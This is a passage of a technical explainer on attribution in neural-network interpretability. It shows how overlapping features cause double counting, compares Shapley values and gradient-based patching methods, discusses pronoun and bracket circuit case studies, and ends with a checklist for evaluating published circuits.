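| Nothing | (½, ½, ½, ½) | ½ | 1 |
| Elephant | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Size | (0, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | ¾ |
| Elephant, then size | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Size, then what remains along elephant | (−⅜, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛) | −⅜ | 0 |

Removing either feature alone takes away the size reader's whole value of ½, so the two effects again add up to twice the truth.

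The order of removal also matters. If the researcher removes size first and elephant second, the second step subtracts ¾ of the elephant direction, including a size component that the first step already removed. The size reading is then −⅜, close to the rabbit's −½. A researcher who meant to delete all information about size would instead make the model treat the elephant as a small animal.

Concepts in real models overlap enough that removing one would also remove part of another. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) measures the overlap between sentiment, expressions of depression and political leaning in five models, using the 20 leading directions of each concept. Based on this overlap, removing the directions for political leaning would leave 82 to 96% of the squared length of the other concepts' directions. Sentiment and depression overlap more, so removing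 one would leave only 67 to 78% of the other.

But ablation effects can also fail to add up when the ablated parts don't overlap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits the contributions of 50 SAE entries in a Qwen model into a part along one dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. Removing the first part raises the model's loss by 4.43 and removing the second raises it by 1.98, about 6.4 in total, but removing both together raises it by only 5.65. The two parts add up exactly in the activation, so the difference must come from later nonlinear steps.

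Separate effects can also add up to less than the joint effect. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if researchers ablate them. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the main heads had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When the method also held some later components at their normal values to stop them compensating, the effect rose to 1.16 for the main heads and fell to 0.60 for the backups. So a discrepancy between separate and joint effects shows that something interacts, but researchers need the read directions to show that overlapping features are the cause.

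### Ways to avoid counting twice

One remedy is to use a different dictionary for each question, with attributes as the nodes for the size reader and animals as the nodes for the elephant reader. Attributions then add up correctly within each graph, but the researcher needs to know in advance which dictionary suits which circuit, and can't combine the two graphs into one picture of the layer.

Another option is to report both effects of ½ without claiming that they add up. Each is the correct effect of removing that feature alone. The researcher then has to give up statements such as "elephant accounts for half of the size reading", which people usually want from an attribution.

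A third option is to remove everything in the span of the two directions at once. On an elephant sentence, this lowers the size reading by ½, which is counted only once and doesn't depend on the order of removal. But it gives one number for the pair, and it affects other features. On a rabbit sentence, removing the elephant–size plane lowers the rabbit reading from 1 to ⅔. In Bushnaq's large model, the fifty attributes span the whole subspace, so removing them together would remove every animal feature.

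### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among several contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the effect of removing the set of features $S$. With $n$ features, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

as *Additive Models Explained* (2025) puts it. In other words, one removes the features in every possible order and averages how much each adds when its turn comes. The shares always sum to the total, and features that contribute equally get equal shares. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists these two properties, along with two others, as the ones that only Shapley values have together.

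For the size reader, whichever of "elephant" and "size" is removed first takes away ½ and the other takes away nothing, so each gets ¼. If we include the other three attributes, they get 0. For the elephant reader, the elephant gets ½ and each attribute gets ⅛. These are the same attributions as in the earlier graph that included every feature at half strength. The shares add up, but the size reader still seems to depend equally on size and on elephants.

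The result also depends on what "removing" a feature means:

| Meaning of removal | Elephant's share of the size reading | Size's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the span of the chosen features | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Subtract each feature's original contribution | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Set the feature's reading to 0 and keep the other reading fixed | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Double counting returns with the second definition, because Shapley values only divide the total they are given. Only the third definition recovers the size reader's actual reading. But setting the elephant reading to 0 while keeping size at ½ requires an activation such as (½, −⅙, −⅙, −⅙), which belongs to no animal. This change is also impossible once all four attributes are included, because their readings determine the elephant reading.

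*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar dispute about predictive models in general. Setting a feature to a baseline value suits questions about mechanism, but critics object that it tests the model on inputs that never occur. An alternative is to average over realistic inputs, and the two methods can give very different results when features are correlated. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version used.

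The amount of computation is another obstacle. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the effect of every subset of features, as *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes, and the large animal model has about 10³¹⁶ subsets. Individual Shapley values also can't show that two features are redundant. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes extensions that add a term for each interaction. For the size reader, the terms are ½ for elephant, ½ for size and −½ for their overlap, which add up to ½. These terms are more informative than two Shapley values of ¼, and with only two features, a researcher can get them from three ablations.

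### What better gradients fix

Much of the research on attribution addresses a different error, that the slope at one point may poorly predict the effect of a large change. *Activation patching* measures the effect directly by replacing one component's activation with its activation from a run on a second input. This requires a separate run for each component or edge, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 Small at around ten thousand. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one gradient, using the standard rule but replacing the node's contribution with the difference between the two activations.

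This estimate fails where the slope is zero. Suppose the size reader feeds a circuit whose output equals the size reading up to ¼ and then stops rising. An elephant's size reading is ½, so the output is ¼ and the slope is 0. Every attribution is therefore 0, although removing size would lower the output to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the same failure in language models. Integrated gradients avoids this failure by averaging the slope over a path between two inputs or activations. From zero to the elephant's activation, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and size gets ½ × ½ = ¼, which is correct.

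But "elephant" also gets 1 × ½ × ½ = ¼, so the two attributions add up to twice the output. Averaging the gradient corrects the slope, but the researcher still multiplies it by the same vectors.

The same holds for curvature. Suppose the output is the square of the size reading, which is ½ for an elephant. The output is then ¼, but the slope is 1, so the standard rule gives ½. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term, which gives exactly ¼. They found that most of the error in language models comes from nonlinear steps after the patched component, not from the component itself. A multi-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on that model.

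They also propose a reliability score, which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. The original size reader is linear, so its second-order term is zero and both attributions of ½ would score as perfectly reliable. Each attribution is correct on its own, and only their sum is wrong.

### Attribution between weight components

Bushnaq and colleagues compute attributions between the weight components of their VPD decomposition. Let $z_c = v_c \cdot a$ be what component $c$ reads, and let $g_b$ be the causal importance of an earlier component $b$. The attribution from $b$ to $c$ is

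$$\text{attr}(b \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial z_b}\right)^{\!*} z_b\, g_b.$$

The asterisk means that the gradient cannot pass through any other component between $b$ and $c$. Without this rule, influence that travels in several steps would be counted more than once. Suppose component A contributes ½ to component C directly and another ½ through component B, so that C has a value of 1. An ordinary gradient attributes 1 to A and ½ to B, a total of 1½. If the gradient stops at B, A and B are each attributed ½.

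Stopped gradients deal with features in sequence. The overlap between "elephant" and "size" isn't a problem, because one earlier component can supply both readings in full. Ablating one reader also no longer disturbs the other, since this removes part of a weight matrix instead of part of the activation. For example, deleting the size reader from the matrix $m\,e^{\top} + c\,s^{\top}$ changes the layer's output from $m + \tfrac12 c$ to $m$ and leaves the elephant reading at 1. Deleting both readers, in either order, reduces the output to zero.

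The attributions still may not sum exactly to a component's reading, because the factor $g_b$ drops components that aren't needed on this input, even if they contribute a little noise, and the remainder of each weight matrix has no node. When an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, the slope is nearly flat, so a gradient still tends to underestimate the effect of the components that directed the attention there.

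For larger models, Cao and colleagues score a pair of components by multiplying the first's average contribution, counted only where the second is active, by the dot product of the first's write direction and the second's read direction. Positive and negative contributions can cancel when averaged over many texts. If a component contributed +½ to the size reader for large things and −½ for small ones, and both were equally common, its average edge would be 0. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also compute a version based on the absolute value of the receiving component's reading, which would give ½.

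### The pronoun circuit

Bushnaq and colleagues' model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Hundreds of components are active on such a prompt, and most have nothing to do with the pronoun. To find the relevant ones, the team kept the components fixed and trained new importances for this one prediction. The training rewards a high probability for "her" and penalises every component that stays important.

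They did this in two ways. The first, adversarial pruning, also tests the importances against random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's own training. To limit the effect of noise, the optimiser that chooses the adversarial masks may only adjust components that were already important on the prompt. The second way multiplies each component by its importance and checks nothing else. The probabilities of "her" were:

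| | Components | Plain masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Pruned with plain masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph is appealing because its two pathways are easy to follow. One detects that "princess" is female, and attention in the last layer carries this information to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. The six components also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

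However, the graph implies that every other component is unnecessary, and the prediction collapsed when the optimiser removed some of them. The result under plain masks was already a warning sign, because six components gave "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that these six are enough to promote "her", but that the model also has pathways that favour other words and components that suppress those pathways. Plain masking removes both, which makes the prediction look easier than it is. Random masks did not reveal the problem. When the team used them to prune a graph to 14 components, the probability also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

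The two main pathways are real parts of the computation, but they don't fully explain it. They have the largest attributions in the graph of 150, and when the team removed one attention component of the first pathway from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

A second prompt, "The prince lost his crown", gave a graph of 160 components, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the princess graph. These include the verb pathway but not the one for femaleness. Plain pruning again left six components, and when the team ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore predict male pronouns unless something marks the person as female.

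The larger graph is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lower its probability from 0.586 to 0.443. Those masks came from a search of only four steps, and VPD's full decomposition performs much worse under longer searches. The graph may also contain components that don't help to predict "her" and stayed only because the optimiser could have exploited their noise. So 150 is a better estimate than six, but not an exact count.

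### The bracket circuit

The second case is a closing bracket. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning left 158 components, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. Attention in the first three of the graph's four stages is easiest to understand from what happens when the team removes parts of it from the full model:

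| Removed at the position of "v" | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Attention output components, second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention output components, third layer | 0.02 |
| Attention output components, fourth layer, except one | 0.498 |
| One MLP component, third layer | 0.243 |
| One MLP component, fourth layer | 0.158 |
| Both MLP components | 0.046 |

The first three stages are the attention layers that carry information from "<" to "v", and in the last, MLP components turn that information into a prediction. The second and third layers work partly in sequence, because information the second layer brings to "v" helps trigger the third layer's search for an earlier opening bracket. Without the third layer's attention components, the model still predicts some closing bracket but can no longer determine which kind, and the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

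A large ablation effect can be misleading. Removing the one component that the team kept in the fourth layer destroys the prediction, but that component probably just sets the typical size of the activations for many later components and has no particular role in closing brackets.

The effects of the two MLP components are almost perfectly additive in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The separate effects are 1.32 and 1.86, which add up to 3.19, and the joint effect is 3.22. In probability, the components look like another case of double counting, but mostly because of the scale. Separately, they lower the probability by 0.304 and 0.389, a total of 0.693, which is more than the 0.547 that could be lost.

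Plain masking was again misleading. It left a 14-component graph that predicts ">" correctly but fails completely under adversarial masks. In the larger graph, removing the second layer's attention components left the probability at about 1.000 under plain masks, so a researcher would have concluded that this layer doesn't matter. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the full model.

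Bushnaq and colleagues think that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, but the argument applies to any circuit found this way, because removing everything outside the circuit at once tests only one altered model.

Some circuits from other models also outperform the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a public benchmark to compare their circuits with those of Matryoshka Attribution, a method that trains circuits to work when everything else is patched. They used a measure that penalises both falling short of the full model and overshooting it, with a maximum of 12 across all tasks. Their own circuits scored 9.1 and the Matryoshka circuits scored 1.0, a difference due largely to overshooting.

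### Why an attribution graph is not yet an explanation of the computation

An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input. A computational graph also contains the function that computes each node's output from its inputs, so one could run it without the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are only attribution graphs.

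Two circuits can have the same attribution graph on one sentence but compute different functions. Suppose one circuit outputs the size reading minus ¼, and another does the same but replaces negative results with zero. For an elephant, with a size reading of ½, both circuits output ¼ and have a slope of 1, so size gets an attribution of ½ in both. For a rabbit, with a size reading of −½, the first outputs −¾ and the second outputs 0. A researcher could not predict this difference from the elephant graph.

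Some of the missing functions should be easy to find, because the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the inputs of MLP neurons read weighted sums of what earlier components wrote, apart from a rescaling step. The functions inside attention and at the neurons are harder to find, because many components can combine nonlinearly there. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two components strongly drive the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs in the first layer hardly interacted. The pairs that did were mostly within groups of related components or involved one of a few components that interact with nearly everything. This is encouraging, but the team calls the measure crude, and it doesn't measure how much the interactions affect the output.

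### Questions to ask about a published circuit

- Do the nodes' values, multiplied by their vectors, add up to the activation without an error node? If they don't, the attributions are not shares of a total, and percentages based on them mean little.

- What did the researchers put in place of the parts they removed? *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses activations from a second prompt. When it uses average activations instead, circuits for the same task score 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in another. A circuit's size therefore holds only for the stated kind of ablation.

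- Did they remove the circuit as well as everything outside it? *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports both tests, and calls a circuit faithful if it works alone and complete if the model without it does no better than one with every node ablated. Backup heads can make a circuit pass the first test and fail the second.

- Does the circuit do better than the full model? If so, the researchers have probably cut out something that normally works against the prediction.

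- Did anyone search for harmful combinations of the parts that the graph leaves out, and for how long? Random combinations missed the problem in the pronoun circuit.

- What else breaks when one removes the circuit? In one Qwen model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a popular gradient method picked heads whose removal disrupted the intended task about as well as any method's on four of five tasks. On three of the five, it damaged the other tasks even more.

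- If two features overlap, did the researchers report the effect of removing both, and on what scale? Separate effects are not enough, and probabilities can make additive contributions look redundant.

- Would another run find the same circuit? Circuits made of heads and layers are often not unique, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the same is true of circuits made of features.

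- Does the explanation predict what happens when one changes a node's value? If a neuron is supposed to matter only by being above some threshold, any ordinary value above the threshold should work equally well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tried part of a stricter test of this kind, causal scrubbing, and found it much harder to pass than replacing the rest of the model with average activations.
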